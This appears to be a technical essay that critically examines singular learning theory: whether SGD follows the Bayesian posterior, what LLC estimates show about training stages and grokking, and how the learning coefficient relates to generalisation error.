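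Noise can also lead SGD to favor some solutions over others that the posterior weights equally. Suppose the model is y = abx + noise and the true function is y = x, so the solutions form the curve ab = 1. With a uniform prior over a large region, the posterior along this curve is uniform in log a, so the stretch from a = 1 to a = 2 has as much probability as the stretch from a = 2 to a = 4. SGD on noisy labels shrinks a² − b² at every step, as in the first example of this model, and approaches a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

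*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for a broad class of continuous symmetries. Gradient noise moves the parameters along the degenerate direction to a unique fixed point, where the noise from different directions balances. This point does not depend on the initialisation. Every point on the curve ab = 1 has an LLC of 1/2, so the LLC does not predict which one SGD approaches.

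### Langevin motion along the minima

If one does assume isotropic noise, much more can be said about degenerate minima of general shape. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Martin Larsson studies the equation

dX = −(1/η) ∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is the training loss minus its lowest value and B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. One unit of time t stands for 1/η² steps of SGD, or 10,000 steps at η = 0.01. As η goes to zero, the first term holds the path ever closer to the zero set of V, and the remaining question is how the path moves along that set.

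With a = x₁ and b = x₂, the earlier loss b²a⁴ becomes V = x₁⁴x₂², which is zero exactly on the two axes. The LLC is 1/4 on the x₂-axis, where x₁ = 0, and 1/2 on the x₁-axis away from the origin.

Suppose the path starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin. There x₂ fluctuates quickly around zero and x₁ changes slowly. With x₁ held fixed, V is quadratic in x₂, so its average is η/2 whatever the value of x₁. The force on x₁ is −(1/η) · 4V/x₁, which averages to −2/x₁. The slow motion is therefore approximately

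dX₁ = −(2/X₁) dt + √2 dB.

The pull towards the origin grows without limit as the path gets closer. X₁² falls by 2 per unit of time on average, so a path starting at x₁ = 1 takes an average of half a unit to reach the origin, which is 5,000 steps at η = 0.01.

When the path reaches the origin, it moves onto the x₂-axis. Near that axis, V is quartic in the fast variable and averages η/4, and the pull on x₂ is only −1/(2x₂). This pull is too weak to hold the path at the origin, and X₂² grows by 1 per unit of time on average. The path may return to the origin many times, but in the limit it never goes back to the x₁-axis.

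The widths of the two valleys explain the difference. The low-loss strip around the x₁-axis has a width proportional to √η/x₁². It widens so fast near the origin that its total area there diverges in the limiting description, and the path cannot leave again. The strip around the x₂-axis has a width proportional to η^(1/4)/√|x₂|, and its area near the origin is finite. When both exponents are 2, as in the loss a²b², the two axes have the same LLC and only the origin has a higher multiplicity. In that case, the path reaches the origin and stops there, although the average time to reach it is infinite.

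Larsson's theorem applies to any nonnegative analytic V. It divides the zero set into strata, each containing the points with one value of the LLC and multiplicity. Larsson studies the Dirichlet form, which determines the diffusion, rather than the paths themselves. This form is the integral of ∇f·∇g against the weight exp(−V/η). For a stratum with coefficient λ and multiplicity m, he takes functions f and g that vanish near more singular strata and change only along the stratum. When multiplied by η^(−λ) (log 1/η)^(1−m), the integral converges as η → 0 to a similar integral over the stratum alone. The limiting form describes a random motion that can leave the stratum only by leaving the region under study or reaching a more singular stratum.

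This suggests that a path moves through increasingly singular strata until it reaches the most singular one accessible from its starting point. Li and colleagues (2022) had proved convergence to a limiting motion, but only where the zero set is smooth and the loss curves quadratically away from it. Larsson covers far more general zero sets but does not prove that the paths themselves converge or show how to join the motions on separate strata into one process. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, only adds a steady pull along each stratum.

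The assumption of isotropic noise fits SGLD better than SGD. If V = 0 means that the network fits every training example exactly, minibatch noise vanishes on the zero set, so SGD stops there, while SGLD keeps moving because of the noise it adds. Larsson says his method does not immediately extend to noise whose covariance equals the Hessian. The method also depends on analyticity, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

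V is also built from the training loss. For b²a⁴, a noisy dataset replaces the crossing axes with the smooth curve ba² = ĉ, as described earlier, so strictly the theorem predicts no transition to a stratum with coefficient 1/4. This may not matter much at practical learning rates. If V = (ba² − ĉ)² and ĉ = 0.001, the points on the axes lie 0.000001 above the minimum, while at η = 0.01 the noise keeps the path about 0.0025 to 0.005 above it. The path should move much as it would around the crossing axes.

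### Zero noise and infinite time

Larsson's limit and the posterior can disagree even when the loss and the noise meet all his assumptions. His path moves continuously through the zero set, so it can reach only the part connected to its starting point, while the posterior concentrates on the most singular stratum anywhere in the set.

Consider a loss V in one parameter with two minima at height zero, separated by a barrier of height 0.1. With w measured from each minimum, V behaves like ½w² near one, with LLC 1/2, and like w⁴ near the other, with LLC 1/4. If the path runs for an infinite time at a fixed η, its density becomes proportional to exp(−V/η), regardless of where it started. The quartic basin holds about 70% of the probability at η = 0.01, 80% at η = 0.001 and nearly all of it as η goes to zero.

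Taking the limits in the other order gives a different answer. If η goes to zero before time goes to infinity, a path that starts in the quadratic basin never crosses the barrier, so the quartic basin's share is zero.

The waiting times show which order is closer to practice. With curvature 1 at the bottom of the quadratic basin and at the top of the barrier, escape takes roughly (2π/η) exp(0.1/η) steps. That is 14 million steps at η = 0.01 and more than 10⁴⁷ at η = 0.001. SGD therefore has three time scales:

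- In about 1/η steps, it descends towards the nearby minima along directions of ordinary curvature.
- In about 1/η² steps, noise moves it a noticeable distance along a connected set of minima.
- Reaching equilibrium across barriers takes a time that grows exponentially in 1/η.

Real training runs are often long enough for SGD to explore a basin but not to cross the barriers between basins, unless those barriers are very low. Comparing the free energies of two disconnected basins would then be little help in predicting which one SGD reaches. The comparison is more relevant when a low-loss path connects the basins, or when it concerns the neighbourhood of a single checkpoint.

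### SGD as slow diffusion

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to derive a local version of the posterior from how weights move late in training. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows like √t. They find that under SGD this distance often grows faster than √t at first, and later like a power of t smaller than 1/2. They describe the slow phase with a fractional Fokker–Planck equation, in which the current rate of change of the probability distribution depends on its past.

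Their theory compares the low-loss region to a porous material and treats the LLC as the dimension of the pores. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how fast SGD explores the region. The volume it has visited after time t grows like t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media then gives

R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)), and D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where D is the effective diffusion coefficient and ξ is the length scale over which one averages the motion. If D is constant in a region and SGD reaches a steady state there, the density of that state is

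p(w) ∝ exp(−L_n(w)/D),

in units where the coefficient of the gradient is 1. Apart from the prior, this is a tempered posterior with nβ = 1/D. The LLC enters only through the temperature, so regions with different LLCs have different temperatures.

To test the power law, Hennick and De Baerdemacker continued training small language models for 1,000 steps on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. They also fine-tuned image classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, first with Adam and then with 2,000 steps of SGD.

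| Model | Exponent of t | LLC estimate | d_s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyStories-1M | 0.33 | 32 | 21.4 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 0.32 | 76 | 48.3 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.49 | 39 | 38.7 |
| ResNet18 | 0.004 | 72 | 0.57 |
| ResNet34 | 0.004 | 74 | 0.62 |
| VGG16 | 0.001 | 160 | 0.14 |

The power law fits closely, with r² of 0.98 for the language models and about 1 for the image classifiers, but the fit does not support the proposed role of the LLC. Hennick and De Baerdemacker measure the exponent from the movement of the weights, then compute d_s as twice the LLC estimate times that exponent. A different LLC value would change d_s but leave the fit the same. Their prediction that d_s is at most the LLC is therefore equivalent to the exponent being at most 1/2, which is what slow diffusion means. For the image classifiers, an exponent of 0.004 means the distance grows by only about 3% between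 step 1 and step 2,000.

The derivation has a gap as well, because it replaces the noise matrix, which is proportional to (η/b)H, with a single number. The stated grounds are that the error is small when the learning rate is small or the batch is large. But the noise shrinks at the same rate as the error. The ratio between the noise in steep and flat directions stays the same, and the steady state depends on that ratio. Larsson's example also shows that a degenerate set need not slow the motion down, since X₂² grows in proportion to time on the x₂-axis, as in ordinary diffusion.

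The most direct test of the steady state used the "moons" dataset, two classes of points in interlocking crescents. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 copies of a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points, each from a different random start. They used draws from SGLD as a proxy for the posterior, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the SGD solutions with its share of the SGLD draws. SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than SGLD did. After they corrected the SGD shares for temperature with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.009 (zero means identical).

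This agreement is weaker evidence than the small number makes it seem. They chose ξ, a free parameter in the formula, by checking how it affected the divergence between the observed and predicted SGD distributions. They also started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest LLC estimates, so the chains could easily miss parts of the posterior that SGD never reached. The choice of ξ also changes how D relates to the LLC. They describe D as higher where the LLC is lower, but for a fixed d_s this holds only when ξ is above 1, and the relation reverses at ξ = 0.5.

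The theory assumes a steady state without showing that training reaches one, and each network trained for only 800 steps, with batches of 128. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that noise could keep probability circulating indefinitely, or that a steady state may not exist. Their conference abstract (2026) accordingly adds "if it exists" to the claim and limits it to plain SGD.

### Which functions SGD finds

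One can also ignore the parameters and compare the functions that SGD and posterior sampling produce. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) did this for small Boolean functions. Two variants of SGD found individual functions with probabilities close to those of approximate Bayesian sampling, but the paper also reported possible cases where SGD diverges from such sampling.

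In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison. In their main experiment, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both networks gave the same labels to 100 test images. This allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions.

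The network was trained a million times with SGD, and each run was stopped at the first epoch without training errors. A million posterior samples were drawn from a Gaussian process, which describes a Bayesian network in the limit of infinite width. The SGD runs and the posterior samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. The probabilities of these functions under the two procedures usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

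The correlation also appeared with other optimisers, with convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, and with an LSTM trained on film reviews. Adding max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, raised the probability of the most accurate function under both procedures. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture determines most of the preference for simple functions, and that batch size, learning rate and optimiser have second-order effects.

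The agreement is less detailed than the figure of 10³⁰ functions suggests. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 error rates, one per image. The two procedures therefore agree mainly on which images are hard. Even this agreement is not guaranteed. When Mingard and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with an infinitesimal learning rate, the functions they found covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs by probability.

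The result supports a Bayesian description of what trained networks compute but doesn't test the predictions involving the LLC. Every point on the two axes of b²a⁴ computes the zero function, but the LLC is 1/2 on one axis, except at the origin, and 1/4 on the other. Comparing functions therefore cannot show whether SGD goes to the more degenerate points. The Gaussian process also has no finite set of weights whose geometry one could examine. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when they sampled the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo.

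A newer comparison does involve a network's internal mechanism. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the posterior for a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token in a sequence. The theory predicts that softmax attention, the kind used in ordinary transformers, jumps from attending evenly to all tokens towards the copying pattern at around 300 training sequences. The transition appeared both in Bayesian sampling and in ordinary training with Adam. This match is in one small model, and the transition occurs as the amount of data grows, not during a training run.

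### Optimiser settings and the LLC estimate

The best-known evidence that SGD favours degenerate solutions comes from Lau and colleagues, who trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, changing one setting at a time.

| Setting varied | Values | Fixed settings | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
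| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Runs with a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum had higher test accuracy and lower LLC estimates. Training loss could not be used to distinguish between the runs because it reached zero in most of them. The learning rate and batch size experiments gave similar results when repeated with a momentum of 0.9. A stronger penalty on large weights also lowered the LLC estimate.

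This pattern does not show that SGD samples from a posterior. The ordinary posterior does not depend on learning rate, batch size or momentum, so if SGD sampled from it accurately, changing these settings would make no difference.

A tempered posterior could depend on the learning rate and batch size, since the quadratic theory gives nβ = 2b/(ησ²). A higher learning rate or smaller batch would then mean a higher temperature. If low-LLC solutions have somewhat higher loss, raising the temperature makes them more likely. But among solutions with equal loss, a tempered posterior makes a solution roughly nβ times more likely if its LLC is lower by 1, ignoring constants. Raising the temperature tenfold cuts this factor from 20,000 to 2,000. For runs that all reach zero training loss, a higher learning rate or smaller batch should therefore weaken the preference for low LLC, which is the opposite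 of the measured effect.

Noise-driven drift along the minima explains the direction of the effect more simply. The distance covered depends on the number of steps times η²/b, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. Over 30,000 steps, the highest learning rate in the first experiment gives 1,600 times as much drift as the lowest. In the second experiment, batches of 16 give 64 times as much as batches of 1,024. A momentum of 0.9 acts roughly like a tenfold higher learning rate. The runs with the lowest estimates may have moved furthest towards degenerate parameters without being near equilibrium.

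Another explanation, unrelated to degeneracy, comes from the cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly with high confidence, the curvature of its loss is roughly proportional to the loss itself. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore cuts the curvature to about a tenth, even if the rest of the geometry is unchanged, and a short sampling chain will then return a lower estimate. A network trained with a high learning rate or momentum reaches low loss in fewer steps. This explanation works less well for batch size, which does not speed up training per step in the same way.

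Hennick and De Baerdemacker did not find the same pattern in fully connected networks on MNIST. Their LLC estimates for SGD correlated relatively weakly with the learning rate, and they attributed the correlation with batch size to the estimator's own sensitivity. Lau and colleagues kept the sampler's batch size fixed at 2,048, so that explanation does not apply to their ResNet18 results. Networks trained with Adam had a lower average LLC estimate than those trained with SGD (3.1 against 12.5) but also lower test accuracy (90.4% against 94.1%), so a relation found by varying one setting of one optimiser may not hold between optimisers.

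Lau and colleagues also compared SGD with entropy-SGD, an algorithm by Chaudhari and colleagues whose objective is closely connected to the LLC. Instead of the loss at w, entropy-SGD minimises a local free energy,

−log ∫ exp(−nβ L_n(w′) − (γ/2)‖w′ − w‖²) dw′.

The integrand is the unnormalised localised distribution from the LLC estimator, centred on w. The gradient of this objective is γ times the difference between w and the average of w′ under that distribution. Entropy-SGD therefore runs a short SGLD chain around the current parameters, averages its positions and moves w towards the average.

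An algorithm designed to minimise free energy should tend to give low LLC estimates. Such estimates would show that the algorithm's objective and the LLC estimator respond to similar geometry, but not that plain SGD minimises free energy.

Minima with the same LLC can also have very different local free energies. Suppose two minima have equal loss and 1,000 curved directions each, with curvature 1 at the first and 0.1 at the second. With nβ/γ = 1,000, the local free energy is lower at the second by about 1,150, so entropy-SGD would strongly favour it. The LLC is 500 at both, and accurate sampling would give estimates of 499.5 at the first and 495 at the second.

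## Phase transitions in the posterior and stages in training

During training, a network's loss often stays almost level for a while and then drops quickly, after which the network behaves differently. Watanabe's free energy formula implies that the posterior can also change abruptly, moving from one region of parameter space to another as the number of examples grows. Researchers in developmental interpretability study whether these two kinds of change are related.

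### Internal model selection

Suppose that region A contains a fairly good minimum, and region B contains one whose loss is lower by ΔL and whose LLC is higher by Δλ. Leaving out the smaller terms, the free energy formula gives

F_A − F_B = n ΔL − Δλ log n.

With few examples, the second term is larger and A has the lower free energy. With many, the first term is larger and B does. The two regions are level when

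n / log n = Δλ / ΔL.

If the LLCs differ by 2 and the losses by 0.01, their ratio is 200 and the critical n is about 1,460. A has 45 times as much posterior probability as B at 1,000 examples, but at 2,000, B has about 120 times as much as A. Chen and colleagues call this competition internal model selection.

The omitted constant terms can shift the critical n. A difference of 3 in A's favour moves the transition in this example to about n = 1,800, and in a large network the difference can be much larger.

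Chen and colleagues show that when the posterior moves through several regions in turn, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before, if the constants are equal. If a middle region breaks this rule, the posterior skips it.

### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

In a Bayesian transition, the ranking of two regions by posterior probability reverses as n grows. In a dynamical transition, the parameters move during training from near one critical point of the loss to near another, without stopping at a third. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever training makes a dynamical transition from A to B, there is also a Bayesian transition from A to B at some n.

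Training lowers the loss, so B always has the lower free energy once n is large enough. The hypothesis therefore fails only if B also has the lower free energy at every smaller n. This happens when B has a lower loss, a lower LLC and a smaller constant term. A fall in the LLC does not by itself refute the hypothesis, because A's constant term might be small enough to give A the lower free energy at small n. These constants are rarely known for large networks, so the hypothesis is hard to refute for them.

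A Bayesian transition that training never makes is not a counterexample to the hypothesis, because the two regions of parameter space could be far apart or have a high barrier between them. The hypothesis also does not predict when in training a transition should occur.

### Polygons in a toy network

Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on their six-number network, whose weight vectors form regular polygons at many critical points. In their data, only one of the six numbers is nonzero at a time. Each polygon has several variants with different biases and LLCs. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and fixes two more weights and one more bias, which raises the LLC by 3/2.

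These two differences alone would put the transition at about 445 examples. The hexagon also has larger weights, which are less likely under the Gaussian prior, and this moves the prediction to 601. To check this prediction, Chen and colleagues drew posterior samples for ten datasets at each n and classified them mainly by the number of corners. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The classification was unreliable below 400 examples.

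This close match depends on whether the squared error is multiplied by ½. The printed formula for the model includes this factor, but the loss values used in the prediction do not. If the sampler used it, the predicted transition would be at about 1,320 examples.

The SGD experiments used 1,000 examples, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. Runs from 30 random seeds started near a square, to make transitions easier to see, and at most eight of these runs had a transition. Another 400 runs started from posterior samples at n = 100. The loss levelled off at values that matched the known critical points, and the LLC estimate rose at each transition. Runs moved between variants of the square, from a square to the pentagon, and from the pentagon to a variant with one positive bias.

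The free energy curves suggested a Bayesian antecedent for all but two transitions, for which the analysis was inconclusive. However, most of these transitions involve squares, where the loss is not analytic, so Watanabe's theorem does not strictly apply. The test was also easy to pass because critical points with lower loss generally have higher LLC estimates in this network, so almost any path of decreasing loss would show the expected pattern.

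The clearest Bayesian transition, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in training. By the formula, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at 1,000 examples, but networks trained by SGD on that many examples did not move from the pentagon to the hexagon.

The move from the pentagon to its variant is also hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD follows the posterior. The variant's loss is 0.0069 lower and its LLC is 1.5 higher, so it should become more probable than the pentagon only at about 1,590 examples. At 1,000, the pentagon is still about 30 times as probable. This does not refute the hypothesis, which allows the Bayesian transition to occur at any n, but SGD moved to a region that is less probable under the posterior for that amount of data than the one it left.

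### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in their small language model and their transformer trained on linear regression. They expected transitions in larger networks to be gradual, with short pauses in between, and defined a stage as the period of change between two pauses. To locate the pauses, they fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was zero or close to zero.

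Each transformer had five stages.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Steps 0–900: predicts the next token from the current one | Steps 0–1,000: ignores the context and predicts zero |
| 2 | 900–6,500: uses token positions and learns common short sequences | 1,000–40,000: learns from the examples in its input |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500: attention to the previous token strengthens | 40,000–126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs |
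| 4 | 8,500–17,000: induction heads form | 126,000–320,000: gets worse still on such inputs |
| 5 | After 17,000: no significant change found | After 320,000: no significant change found |

The stages were fairly repeatable. The first four appeared in all five runs of the language model, although the fifth split further in three of them. All five regression runs had the same five stages. In the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue showed only one of the four boundaries between stages, while the loss curve clearly showed two.

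The match with behaviour is weaker evidence, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in behaviour after finding the boundaries. A long stage will often contain some change by chance, and the second regression stage lasts 39,000 steps. Some changes also cross boundaries. The attention heads that later form the induction circuit begin to connect in the language model's second stage, and attention to the previous token keeps rising through the third and fourth. A stricter test would be to choose the behavioural measures in advance and then check whether changes begin closer to the LLC boundaries than to randomly placed ones.

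Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance for treating a slope as near zero. The boundary between the third and fourth regression stages would disappear under a strict enough tolerance, because the LLC estimate falls on both sides of it and only slows there.

Sampler settings could also move the boundaries. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. Their temperature rule gives nβ ≈ 22, so the estimates describe the loss at a coarse scale. They also used the same random noise at every checkpoint, which smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape. If a boundary reflects the geometry of the loss, it should stay at about the same training step when nβ, the localisation strength and the chain length change.

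### A solution that appears and then fades

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used internal model selection to explain why some networks learn a general method and later stop using it. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 input–output pairs. Each sequence followed a noisy linear rule from a fixed list of M.

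A network can memorise the list and work out which rule fits the current sequence, or it can use ridge regression, which estimates the rule from the sequence itself and also works for rules outside the list. Memorising always gives the lower loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as M grows. Carroll and colleagues expected the LLC of the memorising solution to grow with M. By analogy with the posterior, they expected training to go straight to memorising when M is small, pass through ridge regression before memorising when M is intermediate, and stay with ridge regression for a very long time when M is large.

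The networks broadly followed this pattern. With up to 128 rules, they ended up close to the memorising solution, but with M = 16 to M = 128 rules, they first moved towards ridge regression, so their loss on new rules fell and then rose. With 362 or more rules, they ended at ridge regression. Earlier research had found this temporary move towards ridge regression, so the new evidence comes from the LLC estimates. The estimate for the memorising solution rose with M and overtook the estimate for ridge regression around the values of M at which this behaviour first appeared.

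These estimates come from the final checkpoints of different runs. Comparing the two solutions within a single run would be a more direct test. The estimate for memorising levelled off above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect.

A bigger problem is that, on the Bayesian account, memorising should eventually replace ridge regression for every finite M, but networks trained with M above the threshold never switched. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity, been trained too briefly or lost the ability to change. They also consider that training may differ from Bayesian inference here.

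### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) describe it as a move from a memorising region with a higher LLC to a generalising region with a lower one. The dataset stays fixed during grokking, so they do not equate training time with sample size. They use the theory to determine which region the posterior favours, and experiments to study when the move happens.

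They derive LLC formulas for a two-layer network that squares its hidden activations and learns to add two numbers modulo a prime p. With K hidden units in general position, and K not too large, the coefficient is K(3p − 1)/2. For p = 97 and K = 100, this is 14,500, slightly below half the parameter count (14,550) because each hidden unit has one rescaling symmetry. The formula gives the same value for memorising and generalising solutions that use the same number of units. Under further assumptions about the smoothness of the solution set, a solution that effectively uses only 20 distinct units would have a coefficient of 2,900.

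In experiments by Cullen and colleagues, LLC estimates computed from the training data tracked the start of generalisation and correlated with the severity of grokking. However, the transition doesn't fit the usual trade of higher LLC for lower loss, because the memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss. If the generalising region also has the lower LLC, it has lower free energy at every n unless the constant terms favour memorising. Memorising more examples also generally requires the network to store more, so the memorising region and its LLC may change with n, whereas the free energy formula compares fixed regions.

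Lakkapragada asks whether free energy can predict when a small network will grok, but errors in his LLC estimates would carry over to any free energy calculated from them. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) studies addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97. It relates the simplicity bias described by the learning coefficient to computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

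### Agents that learn from rewards

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* derives the same formula for the critical n, with regret in place of loss and n as the number of recorded episodes. In the main experiment, the goal was in the top-left corner of the grid in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. Agents first moved up or left at random. They then headed for the corner, collecting the goal if they could on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the goal.

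Across 25 runs, LLC estimates for these three behaviours averaged 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. Regret fell at each transition, which is consistent with the theory. The researchers chose these settings because they produced both transitions in the largest share of runs.

The averages can also be used to check the order of the transitions. Rewards in this experiment shrink by 2% for each step of delay. If episodes have no time limit, regret falls by about 0.14 from the first idealised behaviour to the second and by about 0.37 from the second to the third. The critical value of n/log n is then about 700 for the first transition and 540 for the second, which is the wrong order. To leading order, the posterior would skip the middle behaviour and jump from the first to the third when n/log n reaches about 585, but the agents paused at the middle one. Errors in the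 LLC estimates or differences in the constant terms could reverse this result, so it does not refute the theory. However, falling regret and rising LLC estimates are not enough to confirm the predicted sequence.

Some agents skipped the middle behaviour. This always happened when rewards shrank by only 1% per step and the goal was at a random position in 60% or 70% of episodes. The direction of this effect agrees with internal model selection, because weaker discounting and more random goals both make the first fall in regret smaller relative to the second.

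### Explanations that do not need a posterior

Gradient descent can lower loss and raise complexity in steps, even without sampling noise or a shortage of data. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, for example, a deep linear network moves from one saddle point of the loss to another, learning the strongest components first.

Suppose a network must learn two numbers, 2 and 1, each as a product ab of two weights, and every weight starts at 0.001. If training follows continuous-time gradient descent on the loss ½(s − ab)² for each target s, the product for 2 is halfway to its target at time 3.6, and the product for 1 at time 6.9. Starting the weights at 0.000001 instead roughly doubles both times without changing the data, the loss or the posterior.

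Both accounts predict rising learning coefficients, because functions of higher rank generally have higher coefficients in these networks. Experiments could distinguish the two accounts by varying the starting weights with the data fixed, or by varying the number of examples with the number of training steps fixed. If SGD follows the posterior, it should stay at the simpler solution when the dataset is smaller than the critical n. The toy network's move from the pentagon to its variant at 1,000 examples is evidence against this.

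Grokking also has explanations based on training dynamics. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves two simple models exactly and derives the probability of grokking and the distribution of the time it takes. The paper attributes grokking to the locality of the rule being learned. Unlike a comparison of LLCs, this account predicts the timing of grokking.

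Falling LLC estimates are hard to explain on either the Bayesian or the saddle-to-saddle account. The estimates fell in the language model's third stage, in the regression model's third and fourth stages, and late in every gridworld run, when the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in the regression model's final normalisation layer went to zero, making its output insensitive to other parameters. They suggest that this partly explains the fall in that model. They have no clear explanation for the fall in the language model and regard a full theory of such stages as an open problem.

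A lower LLC at equal loss lowers the free energy. But if a rise in the LLC counts as new structure and a fall counts as simplification, any change can be explained after the fact, so researchers must predict the direction in advance for a test to be useful.

Noise-driven drift towards more degenerate parameters could also lower the estimates. If this drift causes a fall under plain SGD, reducing the learning rate tenfold should make the fall about a hundred times slower.

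## What a low learning coefficient says about generalisation

In the ResNet18 experiments, the runs with the lowest LLC estimates also had the highest test accuracy. A second theorem of Watanabe's links the learning coefficient, λ, to how well a model predicts new data. But it can't be used directly to compare two solutions that a network might find for the same task, because it applies to predictions averaged over the posterior and its λ depends on the true distribution.

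### The generalisation theorem

A Bayesian predicts a new example by averaging p(y | x, w) over the posterior. The generalisation error G_n is the amount by which the population loss of this averaged prediction exceeds that of the true distribution. If the model contains the truth and the usual conditions hold, Watanabe proves that the average of G_n over datasets is

E[G_n] = λ/n + smaller terms.

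The free energy formula suggests why. On average, one more example raises the free energy by the loss of the Bayesian prediction on that example. The λ log n term contributes λ log((n + 1)/n) to this increase, which is about λ/n. This is only a heuristic, because the remainder in the formula could also change from one example to the next.

With λ = 1,000 and n = 50,000 examples, the error λ/n is 0.02. For a regular model with ResNet18's 11 million parameters, λ/n would be 110. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so the formula could not be accurate for such a model at that sample size. The post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* disputes the common claim that the learning coefficient controls generalisation in the cases of interest, but accepts the empirical results.

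### Predicting with a single parameter

A network trained by SGD predicts with one parameter setting instead of averaging predictions over the posterior. For a single random draw from the posterior, the average excess loss is (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-likelihoods of the training examples vary across the posterior. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2, so a single draw has on average twice the excess loss of the posterior-averaged prediction.

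For maximum likelihood, λ does not appear in the excess loss. The signal and noise terms from the free energy derivation give the training loss, relative to its value at the truth, as nK − √(nK) ξ_n. Where ξ_n is positive, this is smallest at nK = ξ_n²/4. The excess loss is therefore about ξ_n²/(4n), with ξ_n taken at the best parameter where it is largest. This maximum tends to be larger when there are more best parameters.

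The tiny network y = ba²x² + noise shows the difference. If the true function is zero, λ is 1/4, and if it is y = ½x², λ is 1/2. With a flat prior on a and b, a direct calculation gives these errors for large n:

| Prediction | True function 0 | True function ½x² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior average | 0.25/n | 0.50/n |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.50/n | 0.50/n |
| One posterior draw | 0.60/n | 1.00/n |

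The degeneracy at zero halves the error of the posterior average but doesn't help maximum likelihood, which depends only on the functions the model can express. Replacing ba² with a single weight would not change the maximum-likelihood prediction if both models can express the same multiples of x².

Lau and colleagues expect the learning coefficient to be useful outside the Bayesian setting, but say it is unknown whether its connection with generalisation will hold there.

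### Why would a low coefficient help?

The argument that networks generalise because of their low learning coefficients has three premises:

- Training favours parameters with low learning coefficients.
- Those parameters compute simple functions.
- Simple functions describe the real world well.

The premise about training is uncertain for SGD, which can drift towards degenerate parameters for reasons unrelated to the posterior. It can also fail for the posterior itself if the loss is not analytic. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) gives the example of the loss min(|a|, |b|). This loss is zero on the same cross as the earlier loss ½a²b², but its low-loss region has the same width all along the arms. At a million examples, the box where a and b are both within 0.1 of zero holds about 10% of the posterior on the square, compared with about 39% for ½a²b².

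Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) write in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* that singular learning theory links basins with a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) to lower expected generalisation error. For a region around a minimum with population loss L₀, the average loss of a single posterior draw is L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where λ is the LLC, ν is the singular fluctuation and n is the number of training examples. The link therefore holds between two basins only if they have equal population losses and similar values of ν. With 50,000 examples, reducing λ by 1,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.02. A memorising solution could have the same training loss as a generalising one but a population loss higher by 1 or more, and L₀ would then determine which generalises better, whatever their coefficients.

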